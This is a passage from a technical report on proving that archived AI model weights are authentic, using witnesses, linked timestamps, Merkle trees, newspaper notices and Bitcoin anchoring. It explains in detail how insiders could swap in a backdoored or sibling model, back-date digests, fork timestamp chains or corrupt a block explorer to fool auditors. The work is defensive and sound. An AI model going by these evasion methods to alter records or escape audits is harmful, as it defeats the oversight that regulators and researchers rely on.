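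The developer does not want to plug in a computer that a stranger prepared, and the witness should not trust one that the developer prepared. One compromise is for the witness to bring four identical machines. The developer picks one for the ceremony, in the witness's presence, and takes the other three apart. If the witness had tampered with just one machine, there would be a 75% chance that the developer would inspect it instead of using it.

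Some risk remains, and it grows with each person present. A stolen copy of the weights cannot be recalled, so giving ten organizations this access makes little sense. One or two recomputing witnesses experienced in handling secrets would be enough for most models, and any number of others could sign the digest they announce. In Illinois, the independent auditor that the new law requires would be an obvious candidate.

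The developer can also split the witnessing into two steps. On the day a model is archived, a notary signs the digest that the company reads out, which costs almost nothing and exposes no weights. A few years later, when rival models have overtaken the old one and its theft would matter less, a witness recomputes the digest from the files. If the two digests match, the company did not make up the first one, and nobody has since swapped in files chosen after the archiving date. An insider who read out the digest of W\* on the first day would still pass unless someone also tests whether the archived files are the model that people used.

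### The file of zeros

The main objection to witnessing as a whole is that a company could register the wrong file. In the example from the 2026 proposal for public retention proofs, the file is all zeros. The witnesses would recompute its digest on their own machines, find that it matched every time, and truthfully sign for it. A file of zeros would fail as soon as someone tried to run it, so a company with something to hide would instead register a working model, such as an earlier checkpoint or a version without some embarrassing behavior.

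The proposed auditor could work with the access safety evaluations already require, and would detect a file of zeros within minutes of loading it. Recognizing a sibling of the real model is harder, because it may get similar scores on every standard test. The auditor can send the same prompts to the archived copy and the public service, with random sampling switched off, and compare the answers word by word. The prompts to the public service should come from ordinary customer accounts, since a company that recognized the auditor could answer from the archived copy. This comparison is possible only while the model is in service, which is a good reason to hold the ceremony before retirement. It will also miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, unless the prompts happen to include that phrase.

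A company can make cheating harder by registering the digest when it deploys the model instead of when it retires it. It would then have to prepare the false version before launch, without knowing which behavior will later embarrass it or interest researchers. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed in August 2026 that every deployed snapshot carry an identity hash as part of its model name. Customers who keep logs would then automatically have copies of the digest, and thousands of them could contradict a company that later rewrote its records.

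A server can attach any hash to its answers, though, including that of a file it isn't running. Tang's proposal therefore requires that others can replay the answers under deterministic inference, where the same weights and prompt always give the same output. Someone with access to the weights could take an old answer, check the hash, rerun the prompt and expect the identical text. Large services generally don't work this way today, because their hardware adds numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding slightly and occasionally changes a word in the output.

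Tang also proposes that the company run the safety tests it reports for a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can attest to what it ran, and record the complete transcripts there. The company would also place files with the same hash as the deployed system in escrow, to be revealed on a schedule it commits to beforehand, for instance once public models are ahead on all the risks the company tracks. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

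If customers log an identity hash at deployment, the developer also has to choose which version of the weights to archive. Companies often serve a compressed version, with fewer bits per number. If the archive holds only the uncompressed weights, their hash won't match the one customers logged. The developer can avoid this by including both versions in the archive and the manifest.

If a model never had an identity hash, an auditor can instead run old prompts on the archived files and compare the results with recorded responses, many of which are held by customers and researchers. Completely different weights would be obvious within a few sentences. Whether a subtle alteration can be detected depends on how much text survives. Suppose a substitute produces a different word once in every 10,000 when sampling is off. A record of 100,000 words would then expose it with a probability above 99.99%,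 if the hardware reproduced everything else exactly. In practice, rounding differences might cause as many deviations as the alteration does, and most customers leave random sampling on, which makes their logs much weaker evidence.

An insider who knows the recorded prompts can also train the substitute to answer them as the original did. Logs that the company has never seen are therefore best, but they are hard to get because every prompt to a hosted model passes through the company's servers. The auditor can at least choose recorded prompts at random from a very large pool, so the insider would have to preserve the model's behavior on nearly all prompts.

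A digest registered at deployment seems the most valuable of these replies for the effort it takes. The developer spends a few minutes of computing and gives no one access to the weights, and the digest ties later evidence from auditors and logs to a file the developer had already committed to. It proves little on its own, since a developer could deploy one model and register the digest of another on the same day.

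### Letting the digest choose the witnesses

A company that picks its own witnesses can pick friendly ones. Haber and Stornetta proposed a scheme in 1991 that takes the choice away from it. Many people or organizations sign up in a public directory, each with an identification number and a signing key. The company feeds the digest y into a pseudorandom generator G, a public algorithm whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input, and reads the output as a list of k witnesses:

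G(y) = (id₁, id₂, …, id_k)

It sends y to these k witnesses, and each returns a signed message with the digest and the current time. The k signatures form the certificate. Anyone can later run G on the digest to see who should have signed, and check the signatures.

Suppose an insider swaps the weights in 2035 and needs a certificate dated 2026 for the substitute. Its digest selects a new set of k witnesses, and the honest ones among them will refuse to sign a false date. If a fraction φ of the directory is corruptible, the chance that all k are corruptible is φᵏ, so the insider has to try about φ⁻ᵏ different digests before one selects only accomplices. To make this cost 2⁸⁰ attempts, the scheme needs

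k = 80 / log₂(1/φ)

witnesses. That gives 80 if half the directory is corruptible. Haber and Stornetta considered 90% a highly pessimistic estimate and noted that even this does not make k prohibitively large. It comes to 527.

They also mentioned an obstacle for the forger, who must find a plausible document that hashes to a convenient value. This would be difficult with a contract but not with weights, because the lowest bit of a single weight hardly ever affects what the model does. Eighty such bits give 2⁸⁰ variants of the substitute that all behave alike. Each attempt also takes little computation, because an insider who changes bits only at the end of one shard has to redo just the last hashing step and the dozen or so hashes up to the root. If the witnesses sign a salted commitment, the insider can leave the weights alone and try new salts, at about one hash per attempt.

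All the security therefore has to come from k, and 2⁸⁰ attempts is no longer a comfortable margin. The world's Bitcoin miners compute that many hashes in about twenty minutes, although their machines can't compute anything else. Forcing an attacker to make 2¹²⁸ attempts takes 128 witnesses at φ = 0.5 and 843 at φ = 0.9.

Some of those witnesses will be on holiday or out of business. Haber and Stornetta suggest accepting signatures from any k′ of the k witnesses, but note that k must then be larger. With 80 witnesses, half of them corruptible, requiring only 60 signatures cuts the expected number of attempts from 2⁸⁰ to about 233,000, which an ordinary computer gets through in seconds. To get back to around 2⁸⁰, the directory would have to supply about 400 witnesses, of whom 300 must sign.

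The witnesses don't have to keep records. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) points out that the signatures themselves are evidence that many parties witnessed the event, so the certificate stays valid even if every witness forgets about it. The archive can store the certificate next to the weights. An insider could delete it there, so the rules need to treat a missing certificate as a failed check. The insider cannot forge a new one as long as the witnesses' old signing keys remain secret.

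Hundreds of randomly chosen witnesses cannot each inspect terabytes of secret weights, so, like the notary, they sign a digest they are given. Their signatures date the digest but do not connect it to any files, so at least one witness must still recompute it from the weights. An AI company would also need a directory of several hundred parties who answer signing requests promptly, and someone would have to keep the company from filling it with parties it controls.

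## Linked timestamping

Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper, which proposed letting the digest choose its witnesses, also describes a scheme with a single timestamping service that, they argued, nobody has to trust. They started from the laboratory notebook. An inventor fills its numbered, sewn-in pages in order and leaves none blank, so adding an entry later leaves traces. Changing a digital file leaves no such traces. A client could deposit a copy with a service that records the date, but the two could later agree to claim an earlier one. Haber and Stornetta wanted to make false dates infeasible even when the service colludes with its client.

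An insider who replaces a model in an AI archive in 2035 may want a timestamping service to issue a certificate that dates the substitute's digest to 2026. The insider may bribe someone at the service, or the developer may have influence over the service as its largest customer.

### Timestamps that rest on a signature

The common kind of timestamp does not protect against such collusion. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, specifies how it works. The client sends a timestamping authority a hash and, optionally, a random number. The authority returns a token containing the hash, the time and a serial number, signed with a key used only for this purpose. The authority checks only that the hash has the right length, and the token does not name the client.

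The standard describes the authority as a trusted third party, and the date depends on that trust because anyone who can use the key can sign any date. If the key leaks, nobody can rely on even the genuine tokens signed with it. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of all its tokens, which may help distinguish genuine tokens from back-dated ones, or that the client get tokens from two authorities. An authority that destroys its 2026 key cannot sign with it in 2035, but outsiders have to trust its claim that it destroyed the key. The standard also lets an organization run an authority for internal use, but an archive that did this would give insiders control of the key.

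Signing companies sometimes back-date certificates. Browsers had decided to reject website identity certificates based on SHA-1 if they were dated 2016 or later, so WoSign, a Chinese company that signed such certificates, put 2015 dates on new ones. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, WoSign at first denied this and then admitted to 64 cases. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had sorted the certificates in WoSign's log by entry number. The dates rose roughly in order up to 31 December 2015, and then came 64 certificates all dated 20 December. Google (2016) reported that the investigation found WoSign had acted knowingly, to get around the browsers' restrictions. The order of the log entries was one of several clues that exposed the false dates. Checking signatures could not have exposed them, because every signature was valid.

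### The linking scheme

Haber and Stornetta made the order of requests part of each timestamp. The nth client sends a hash yₙ and an identification number idₙ. The service returns a signed certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time and Lₙ is linking information taken from the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

H is a collision-resistant hash function. After the next request arrives, the service also sends client n the identity of the client who made it, idₙ₊₁. Anyone who doubts client n's certificate can then ask client n+1 for its certificate and check that the linking information there contains yₙ and H(Lₙ). The challenger can continue forward to client n+2 or backward to client n−1, for as long as they like.

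Suppose an AI developer is the third of five clients on a day in 2026:

| n | Client | Value submitted | Linking information in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | y₁ | L₁, from the request before |
| 2 | Law firm | y₂ | L₂ = (t₁, id₁, y₁, H(L₁)) |
| 3 | AI developer | y₃, the model's digest | L₃ = (t₂, id₂, y₂, H(L₂)) |
| 4 | Photographer | y₄ | L₄ = (t₃, id₃, y₃, H(L₃)) |
| 5 | University | y₅ | L₅ = (t₄, id₄, y₄, H(L₄)) |

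In 2035, an insider at the developer wants the third entry to contain the substitute's digest, y₃\*. The insider can easily replace the developer's own certificate, C₃, if the service will sign a new one, and L₃ can stay the same because it depends only on earlier requests. But the linking information in the photographer's certificate, L₄, contains the original y₃. If the photographer agrees to swap that certificate for a new one, L₄ changes, so H(L₄) no longer matches the university's certificate. The university and every client after it would also have to agree to swap their certificates.

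The insider could shorten the chain of accomplices by finding a false L₄ with the same hash as the real one, which would be a collision in H. The insider would still have to persuade the photographer.

### The argument against false dates

The case against back-dating has five premises:

1. Only the service can sign certificates, so a forger needs its help.
2. Each certificate contains the previous request and, through H, fixes everything before it.
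3. By the time of the forgery, other clients already hold the certificates that followed the claimed date.
4. Nobody can fit a new document in front of those certificates without finding a collision in H.
5. A challenger who follows the chain from the forged certificate will reach those clients, and they will show the genuine ones.

The first premise only excludes outsiders. Haber and Stornetta remark that the dating does not depend on signatures, so it would survive a break of the elliptic-curve signatures that many systems use today. By contrast, an RFC 3161 token signed with a broken scheme would lose its value unless someone had protected it in time.

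Forward-dating, giving a document a later date than the true one, fails because a certificate dated Friday must contain the last request before it, and on Monday nobody knows what that request will be. The owner can still wait until Friday to have an old file stamped, so a timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was new then. Haber and Stornetta saw one exception, where stamping is part of creating the record, as when a telephone switch links each call to the one before.

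The time tₙ is still only the service's claim. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* (1998), advise checkers to occasionally have their own random numbers stamped and to compare other timestamps with those. They also show how to establish when a document was signed. The signer first has a random number stamped, includes that timestamp in the document, signs it, and has the signature stamped. A witness at an archiving ceremony could do the same with their statement to prove that they signed it between the two stamps.

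### Fake chains and forks

Haber and Stornetta conceded that their scheme allows one attack, in which the service prepares a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger it expects. Making the chain takes very little computation, but the attack also needs people who will answer when a challenger telephones the clients named in it and vouch for the fake certificates.

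To make the scheme sturdier, they also proposed linking each request to the k requests before it:

Lₙ = [(tₙ₋ₖ, idₙ₋ₖ, yₙ₋ₖ, H(Lₙ₋ₖ)), …, (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))]

Any of the next k clients can then confirm a certificate, so it matters less if some have lost theirs. If only 30% of clients keep their certificates, the chance that at least one of the next k can confirm it rises from 30% with k = 1 to 97% with k = 10. To insert a document into the existing chain, a forger would need a collision that works for k certificates at once. However, each certificate grows about k-fold, and the client has to wait for k further requests before it knows who all of the next k clients are.

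Premise 5 turned out to be false. Just (1998), in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, described an attack in which a dishonest service forks the chain by issuing two different certificates that both follow the same one. This is possible because a certificate determines only what came before it. The attack needs neither a collision nor a long fake chain.

In the example, the service signs a second third certificate in 2035:

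C₃\* = (3, t₃, id₃, y₃\*, L₃)

A challenger who checks backwards finds nothing wrong, because L₃ fits the law firm's certificate and the service correctly told the law firm in 2026 that the next client was the developer. To check forwards, the challenger asks the developer who came next. The service never signed that part of the answer, so the developer can name a customer from 2035 whose certificate the service has linked to y₃\*, and nobody contacts the photographer.

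As Just noted, an attacker can prepare such places by regularly having meaningless documents stamped. Linking to k neighbors does not prevent this, since the attacker only has to submit k documents in a row. A developer that stamps ten checkpoints in a row meets this condition for k = 10.

The fork leaves a nine-year gap between C₃\*, dated 2026, and the next certificate on its branch, dated 2035. A challenger should notice a gap that long, though the original scheme set no limit on gaps, and Just thought a limit would be hard to enforce. An insider who back-dates by a day at a service that issues few certificates would leave nothing unusual. If someone does find both branches, the service can say that a thief must have used its key, and a judge cannot tell which branch is real.

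A checker avoids the trap by working backwards from the university's certificate, or from any later value that they have from an independent source. Each hash allows only one predecessor, so they arrive at the photographer and then at the original y₃. According to Just, the service must store the timestamps authentically or publish them widely, for instance in a newspaper, a step others had treated as an extra safeguard.

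### Rounds and trees

Walking back through a chain is slow. If a trustworthy value occurs once every N requests, the checker may have to find the people who hold N certificates and go through them all. In 1992, Bayer and colleagues reduced this to log₂ N steps. The service collects all requests of a round, which might last a second or a day, combines them in a Merkle tree, and publishes only the root. Each client keeps their document and the hashes along the path to the root, and notes whether each hash goes on the left or the right.

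In a round of a million requests, a client needs a path of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, where the linear chain might require a million steps. The path and the publicized root are enough to verify the timestamp, so the client no longer depends on strangers keeping their certificates. An AI developer can store the path next to the weights. An insider can delete the path but cannot make one that connects a new digest to the old root.

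Bayer and colleagues wanted a way to enter many ordinary transactions into the historical record, and they compared the hash tree to a tournament. Local winners go on to regional rounds and then to a global one, and every participant can prove they took part by remembering a short list of opponents. The tournament needs no central service. People in the Western and Eastern hemispheres could compute separate winners for the same hour, and anyone could combine the two.

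In the version that Buldas and colleagues described in 1998, the rounds also form a chain. The value for round r is

Rᵣ = H(rootᵣ, Rᵣ₋₁)

so each round's value depends on all earlier rounds.

With trees, only the service determines the order of requests within a round, so nobody can prove which of two came first. A commercial system called Digital Notary limited its rounds to one second for this reason. This weakness matters little for an archive, because a developer who wants to prove that a digest existed in March 2027 can use day-long rounds. A more important weakness is that a tree guarantees no minimum number of witnesses. If only three clients take part in a round and nobody else receives the root, only those three can contradict a forger.

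### Links to two earlier entries

The 1998 scheme keeps the strict order of a chain and nearly the speed of a tree. Each timestamp links to the one just before it and to one carefully chosen earlier timestamp. Timestamp 10, for example, links to 9 and 7. To show that timestamp 4 came before timestamp 10, a checker follows the path 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, which skips 9 and 8.

The savings grow with the length of the chain. Buldas and colleagues proved that a path from entry b back to any earlier entry needs at most 3⌈log₂ b⌉ − 2 steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the millionth entry, that is at most 58 steps. A short path helps in disputes over which of two digests came first, even if the service received both in the same round.

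They noted that anyone can produce a fake chain, so they required the service to publish the value of each round regularly. Publication also protects an honest service. If someone presents a timestamp that the service never issued, the service can disclose all the timestamps of that round and let others recompute the published value. A client should check a new timestamp at once, while the service's signature is still good evidence against the service.

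### What the proofs assume

For more than a decade, specialists assumed that these schemes are secure if the hash function is collision-resistant. Buldas and Saarepera tried to prove this in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes* (2004) and found that the accepted definition of security was wrong. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker produced a valid certificate for a value x that nobody had submitted. An attacker can easily do this by picking x and z at random, submitting h(x, z), where h is the tree's hash function, and adding z to the front of the path that comes back. But x did exist at the time, so the date is true and the attack harms nobody.

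Their new definition is based on an attempted theft. Bob, who is colluding with the service, has it publish values he prepared in advance. Alice later writes a description of an invention. Bob puts his own name on it and tries to find a path from his version to one of the published values. The scheme is secure if his chance of success is negligible. An insider with a newly trained substitute model is in much the same position as Bob.

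Buldas and Saarepera proved security in this sense under four assumptions:

- Both hash functions, the client's and the service's, are collision-resistant.
- The published values are in a repository that accepts only additions and that the checker can read without interference.
- The attacker could not have predicted the back-dated document when preparing the published values.
- The checker accepts a path only if its shape, meaning its sequence of left and right turns, is on a limited list fixed in advance.

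A model trained in 2035 on new data meets the third assumption. A substitute that the insider already had in 2026 does not, but the insider could have had that substitute stamped honestly in 2026. The fourth assumption is easy to satisfy by giving all trees the same height, but no scheme in use at the time checked for it, so none was provably secure. The restriction is hard to avoid because standard methods of proof cannot derive security from collision resistance alone. The paper shows this by constructing an artificial setting, not an attack on real systems, in which a hash function resists collisions and an attacker can still back-date.

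The proof is also loose. It turns a back-dating attack into a way of finding collisions, but the collision search takes roughly the square of the number of operations in the attack. Finding a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, so the theorem rules out only back-dating attacks that take fewer than about 2⁶⁴, a number within reach of a well-funded team. Known attacks take far more. An archive that wants the theorem itself to give a comfortable margin can use SHA-512, which raises the bound to about 2¹²⁸.

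An auditor can take the place of the list of shapes. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Universally Composable Time-Stamping Schemes with Audit* (2005), wrote that insider threats had in practice far exceeded outside ones. In their scheme, the service gives an auditor the complete list of requests for each round, and the auditor recomputes the root. This prevents Bob's attack, which requires the service to publish a value without knowing what it was computed from. The audit can come before publication or long afterwards, such as once a year. They proved that any scheme with so strong a guarantee must send almost all requests to the auditor. This is a small burden, since a million SHA-256 hashes take up only 32 MB.

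Buldas and Laur (2006) showed that timestamps can be secure even if the hash function that clients apply to their documents is not collision-resistant. A model archive should still use a collision-resistant function, because an insider who has prepared a harmless and a backdoored file with the same digest can swap them, and the timestamp will still be valid. *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) extends the formal analysis to timestamps that are renewed over decades.

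### A chain that one company keeps alone

A hash chain is easy to program, so many record-keeping tools now have one. In its simplest form, each entry's link value is vₙ = H(yₙ, vₙ₋₁). If all five entries from the example are in one company's storage, the insider replaces the third and recomputes the rest:

v₃\* = H(y₃\*, v₂)

v₄\* = H(y₄, v₃\*)

v₅\* = H(y₅, v₄\*)

The insider then overwrites v₃, v₄ and v₅. Every link matches, so verification succeeds. This attack is the same as rewriting a single digest, except that the insider has to compute two more hashes.

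*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a software library that records the steps of AI-assisted work in such a chain. In 2,000 random trials, a test program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and verification caught every case. The program never recomputed all the later hashes, however. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could do so, and leaves the remedy, publishing the latest hash externally, to future work. Recording 100,000 entries took about 39 microseconds each, so rewriting the whole chain would take around four seconds.

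The "Merkle Weight Chain" applies the idea to models that keep learning while in use. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, defines it as

h₀ = Hash(W₀), hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

where Wₜ are the weights after update t and Bₜ is the data used for that update. The accompanying proposition holds that a change to any earlier weights invalidates all later hashes, so a validator need only verify the last one, h_T. The proof follows the change forward to h_T and then relies on a validator who already holds the true h_T. If the company supplies h_T on the day of the check, it can supply a recomputed one.

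The formula also creates a storage problem because it hashes the weights themselves. Recomputing the chain requires every version of the model, and Nagaraj considers storing them all infeasible. Chaining digests of the weights instead would let a checker verify the links from a few dozen bytes per version.

An outside copy of a chain value protects only the entries up to that value. Someone who holds v₃, v₄ or v₅ can detect a change to the third entry, but someone who holds only v₂ cannot. If the company sends out its latest value every Friday, it has four days to rewrite Monday's entry undetected. The outsider should also record the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, explains about its own audit log that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks just like one that was never longer.

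Bayer and colleagues suggested a way to divide the work in 1992. A company links its own records in a chain and sends the final value for each period to a service run by a group of parties, which combines many such values in a tree. Haber and Stornetta recommended stamping everything routinely, so that by the time anyone knows which record is embarrassing, it is too late to alter it. A developer could enter every checkpoint's digest in a daily log and send out one hash each evening. The recipient has to be independent, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log controlled by whoever holds the records still requires trusting that operator.

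Even a well-anchored chain cannot show what the company never entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of AI agents, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them. If a developer archives twelve models but has only eleven digests stamped, the chain will be intact, and only a separate list of the developer's models can show that one is missing.

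## Publishing digests in independent venues

Timestamps and witness statements protect a digest only while somebody outside the company keeps the evidence. By publishing the digest, a developer can leave copies with thousands of people without needing their agreement to keep them. Bayer and colleagues wrote in 1992 that establishing that a document existed before a certain moment requires causing an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. Printing a model's digest in a newspaper is such an event, because nobody could have computed the digest without the file.

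Conversely, a document that contains news nobody could have predicted, such as the day's closing stock prices, must be younger than the news.

### Why scattered copies are hard to rewrite

Suppose a newspaper prints a digest in 2026 and 100 libraries keep the issue. An insider who swaps the weights in 2035 has to replace the page in every library, including those they don't know about, because a single genuine copy that turns up later would expose the forgery. Even with a 90% chance of success at each library, the chance of replacing all 100 copies is about 1 in 38,000 if the attempts are independent. If all the libraries replaced their paper copies with the same online database, the insider would only have to alter that database.

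In DSHR's Blog (2025), David Rosenthal recalls modelling LOCKSS (Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) on paper libraries to make it extremely difficult for even a powerful adversary to delete or change web content without detection. LOCKSS had been running for a few years when Bitcoin appeared, and Rosenthal writes that its designers had by then learned how difficult decentralization is online.

### The notice in The New York Times

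Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, has sold linked timestamps since 1995. To anchor its chain publicly, it published the latest hash in a small classified ad in the national edition of the Sunday New York Times, as Haber recounts in Scanalyst's *Genesis of Blockchain*. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) calls this the longest-running chain of hashes. Each printed hash depends on every request since the start, so one ad a week serves all customers.

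A customer receives a "seal", which ties the file's digest to a time and to that week's printed value. A checker needs only the file, the seal and the newspaper. Surety's *Long-Term and Independent Proof of Record Integrity* points out that institutions worldwide, including the Library of Congress, archive the newspaper, so the check should work in 150 years, whether or not the company still exists. Surety also computes each digest with two hash functions, SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160, in case one fails.

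Surety advertises that nobody, including Surety, can backdate a timestamp. The newspaper ad guarantees this only for weeks whose value is already in print. The legal blog Letters Blogatory, which came across the ad in July 2018, objected that it cannot show that the clock on Surety's computer was right. The ad does show that the file existed before the Sunday the ad ran, which is precise enough to expose a substitute made in 2035.

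It is unclear whether the notice still appears. Surety's website describes it in the present tense but gives no date. One of the inventors showed an audience the ad in October 2019, according to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*. A search in late 2026 found no later dated sighting. A developer who wants to rely on the notice should first buy a Sunday paper and check for it. Even if the ads have stopped, the old ones still date everything Surety stamped before the last one appeared.

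The Estonian company Guardtime runs a similar service that builds on the work of Buldas and his colleagues, and has published its hash values in newspapers such as the Financial Times.

A developer could also buy its own notice, with the model's name and digest in plain text. A reader could then compare the digest directly, without a seal. Unlike the hashes that Surety prints, the notice would also show which company made the claim and which model it was about.

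### Deposits with archives, and the ARCHANGEL trial

A developer can also deposit a signed statement of the digest with a national archive or a university library. The archive records when it received the statement and catalogs it under the developer's name, so a checker in 2050 can ask for it. But there may be only one copy, and the checker has to trust the archive's staff. *ARCHANGEL* (Collomosse, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes how archives today are trusted at face value because of their reputation. An insider with one accomplice on the staff might be able to replace both the statement and the catalog entry.

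ARCHANGEL was an attempt to remove this weakness by having several archives share a ledger of digests. The University of Surrey, the UK's National Archives and the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, worked on it from July 2017 to July 2019. According to the University of Surrey's *ARCHANGEL*, each archive could check the ledger and add records but could not change existing ones. The ledger used "proof of authority", in which a fixed group of known members approves new entries. A forger would need the cooperation of many of these archives, in different countries, to rewrite an old digest.

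The Open Data Institute reports that the work ended in a pilot across five countries, with the national archives of Britain, Estonia and Norway among the participants. The pilot is good evidence that public archives are willing to hold digests for one another, but weaker evidence that they would keep doing so for decades, since a shared ledger needs members who pay for its upkeep after the research grant ends. Keller and Higgins, two of the project's technologists, warned in *Challenges in using blockchain to build trust in digital archiving* that setting up such a ledger is not simple. An AI developer can get part of the benefit without a ledger by sending the same signed statement to five archives.

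### Anchoring a digest in Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a public record of payments that thousands of computers around the world copy and check. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block of transactions. To do so, the miner has to find an 80-byte block header whose hash falls below a set limit, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Each header contains the hash of the one before it, so a forger who changes an old block must redo the work for that block and all later ones, and overtake the other miners, who keep adding to the genuine chain.

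A block has little room, and each transaction costs a fee. OpenTimestamps, a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, gets around this by putting any number of digests into one transaction:

1. The developer's software takes the digest d of the model's manifest, appends a random number and hashes the result, so that the service does not learn d.
2. An aggregation server combines everything it receives within one second in a Merkle tree and sends the root to a calendar server.
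3. The calendar server collects such roots, combines them in a larger tree and places the top value in a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner includes the transaction in a block. The block's transactions form a Merkle tree of their own, and its root is part of the block header.
5. The developer downloads the path that leads from d to the header and keeps it in a small file.

The path is a list of operations, each of which adds given bytes before or after the current value or hashes it. A checker computes d from the weights, applies the operations in order, and compares the result with the Merkle root in the header of the block identified in the file. As with any hash tree, an insider cannot construct a path from a substitute's digest d\* to the root of a 2026 block.

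The method scales well. Todd used it to timestamp all 750 million files of the Internet Archive, a library of web pages, books and videos. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* points out that not even the Internet Archive can now alter them unnoticed.

The path matters as much as the block, because the blockchain contains only a root that covers many people's digests, and nobody can find a model's digest by searching it. An insider can delete a path kept only in the company's archive, so the developer should give copies to the witnesses and print the path's location in the model's public documentation.

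The developer also has to fetch the path. The service confirms a submission within about a second, but the developer then has only the calendar server's promise to put the digest into Bitcoin and make the path available. Todd calls the calendars a central point of failure, so his software uses two at once by default. It can later download the complete path, after which the developer no longer needs either calendar.

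### How precise block times are

Bitcoin's rules give the miner some freedom in choosing the time written into the block header. The time must be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, and other computers reject a block dated more than about two hours ahead of their own clocks. Block 156,114, for example, is dated about two hours earlier than the block it follows. Todd estimates that a block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners try to falsify it, and almost certainly to within a day.

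A block's number, called its height, gives its exact position in the chain. Block 156,114 came after block 156,113, even if its timestamp is earlier. A checker should compare heights to determine which of two digests came first, but this can't order two digests in the same block.

### A 2026 proposal with model weights as its example

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet and lets anyone submit a draft. Jonna Fassbender, whose company Umarise runs a timestamping service based on OpenTimestamps, submitted one in April 2026. *External Temporal Anchoring for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) specifies how to anchor records in Bitcoin and how to check the result. The IETF's site lists it as an individual draft intended to be informational. The IETF has not adopted it, and each version expires after six months.

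In Fassbender's motivating example, an AI laboratory registers its weights and safety evaluations with a transparency service, an outside operator that logs signed statements and returns receipts. Regulators ask how they can rule out that the laboratory registered the weights after the evaluation was public and back-dated the entry. The log alone cannot settle this, because its operator controls its clock. Fassbender proposes anchoring the hash of the signed statement in a Bitcoin block. If the statement contains the weights' digest, the regulators can conclude that the weights existed before that block.

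According to the April version, regulators could expect this guarantee within 10 to 60 minutes. The September version, Fassbender's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, puts the typical wait at hours. In three batches in August 2026, the wait for a block ranged from 6 minutes to almost two hours. The draft also requires six confirmations, meaning the block itself and five more on top of it. Those five take about another hour, and the digest is not anchored until then.

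An earlier text from May, *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (Fassbender, 2026), let a checker take Bitcoin data from any block explorer, a website that displays the contents of the blockchain. Under the September version, a program may call a proof "valid" only if it has itself established that the block belongs to the chain with the most work behind it. Otherwise it must return "unverifiable". Fassbender admits that the reference verifier Umarise publishes gets its block headers from a single block explorer, so it can never return "valid" under the draft's own rules.

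This removes most of the protection Bitcoin was supposed to provide. Rewriting a 2026 block would take more computing power than any insider has. But a user of the reference verifier sees whatever the explorer reports, and the explorer does not have to supply proof of work. An insider could make up a path from d\* to an arbitrary root, then hack the explorer or bribe its operator to display that root for a block from 2026. The insider would need to corrupt only one website, as the Linux Mint intruders did. Asking a second explorer makes the attack harder, but Fassbender rightly calls agreement between two explorers corroboration, not validation.

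The remedy requires fairly modest computing resources. A checker can run the standard Bitcoin software, even in a mode that discards old transactions. The headers of the whole chain take up about 80 MB, and an ordinary computer can verify the proof of work in each one.

Umarise's own two services have had a similar gap. The older one, which produced most of the existing anchors, marks a proof as "anchored" without comparing it with a block header or counting confirmations. According to the draft's introduction, neither service counts confirmations, but according to an appendix, the newer one has done so since August 2026. The newer service now also checks the work in every header back to a fixed starting point, but it does not compare the total work of competing branches.

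None of this damages the proofs, because anyone who holds a path can check it again with better software. Tiago Pinto, who wrote an independent implementation from the published text, checked a proof from the newer service with his own Bitcoin node in August 2026, and it passed. He had received only the digest, so his test could not show which file it belonged to.

A Bitcoin anchor also lacks a legal status that some ordinary timestamps have. EU law presumes that a "qualified" timestamp, issued by an officially approved provider, shows the correct date. Fassbender does not claim this presumption for a Bitcoin block and suggests using both kinds of timestamp.

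### What a forger would have to alter

The venues differ in what a forger has to change and in how a checker finds the record decades later:

| Venue | What a forger must alter | How a checker finds the record in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in a printed newspaper | The paper or microfilm in every library | By the date and page of the issue |
| Deposit with one archive | The document and the catalog entry | By the developer's name in the catalog |
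| Ledger shared by archives | The copies of enough members to outvote the rest | By asking any member, if the ledger still runs |
| Bitcoin | The block and all blocks after it | By the block height in the path file |

A printed notice and a Bitcoin anchor complement each other. The notice names the model and needs no special file, while the anchor gives a more precise date and does not depend on a publisher. A developer could print the model's name, the digest and the block height in one ad.

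### Unread notices, closed venues and the future of Bitcoin

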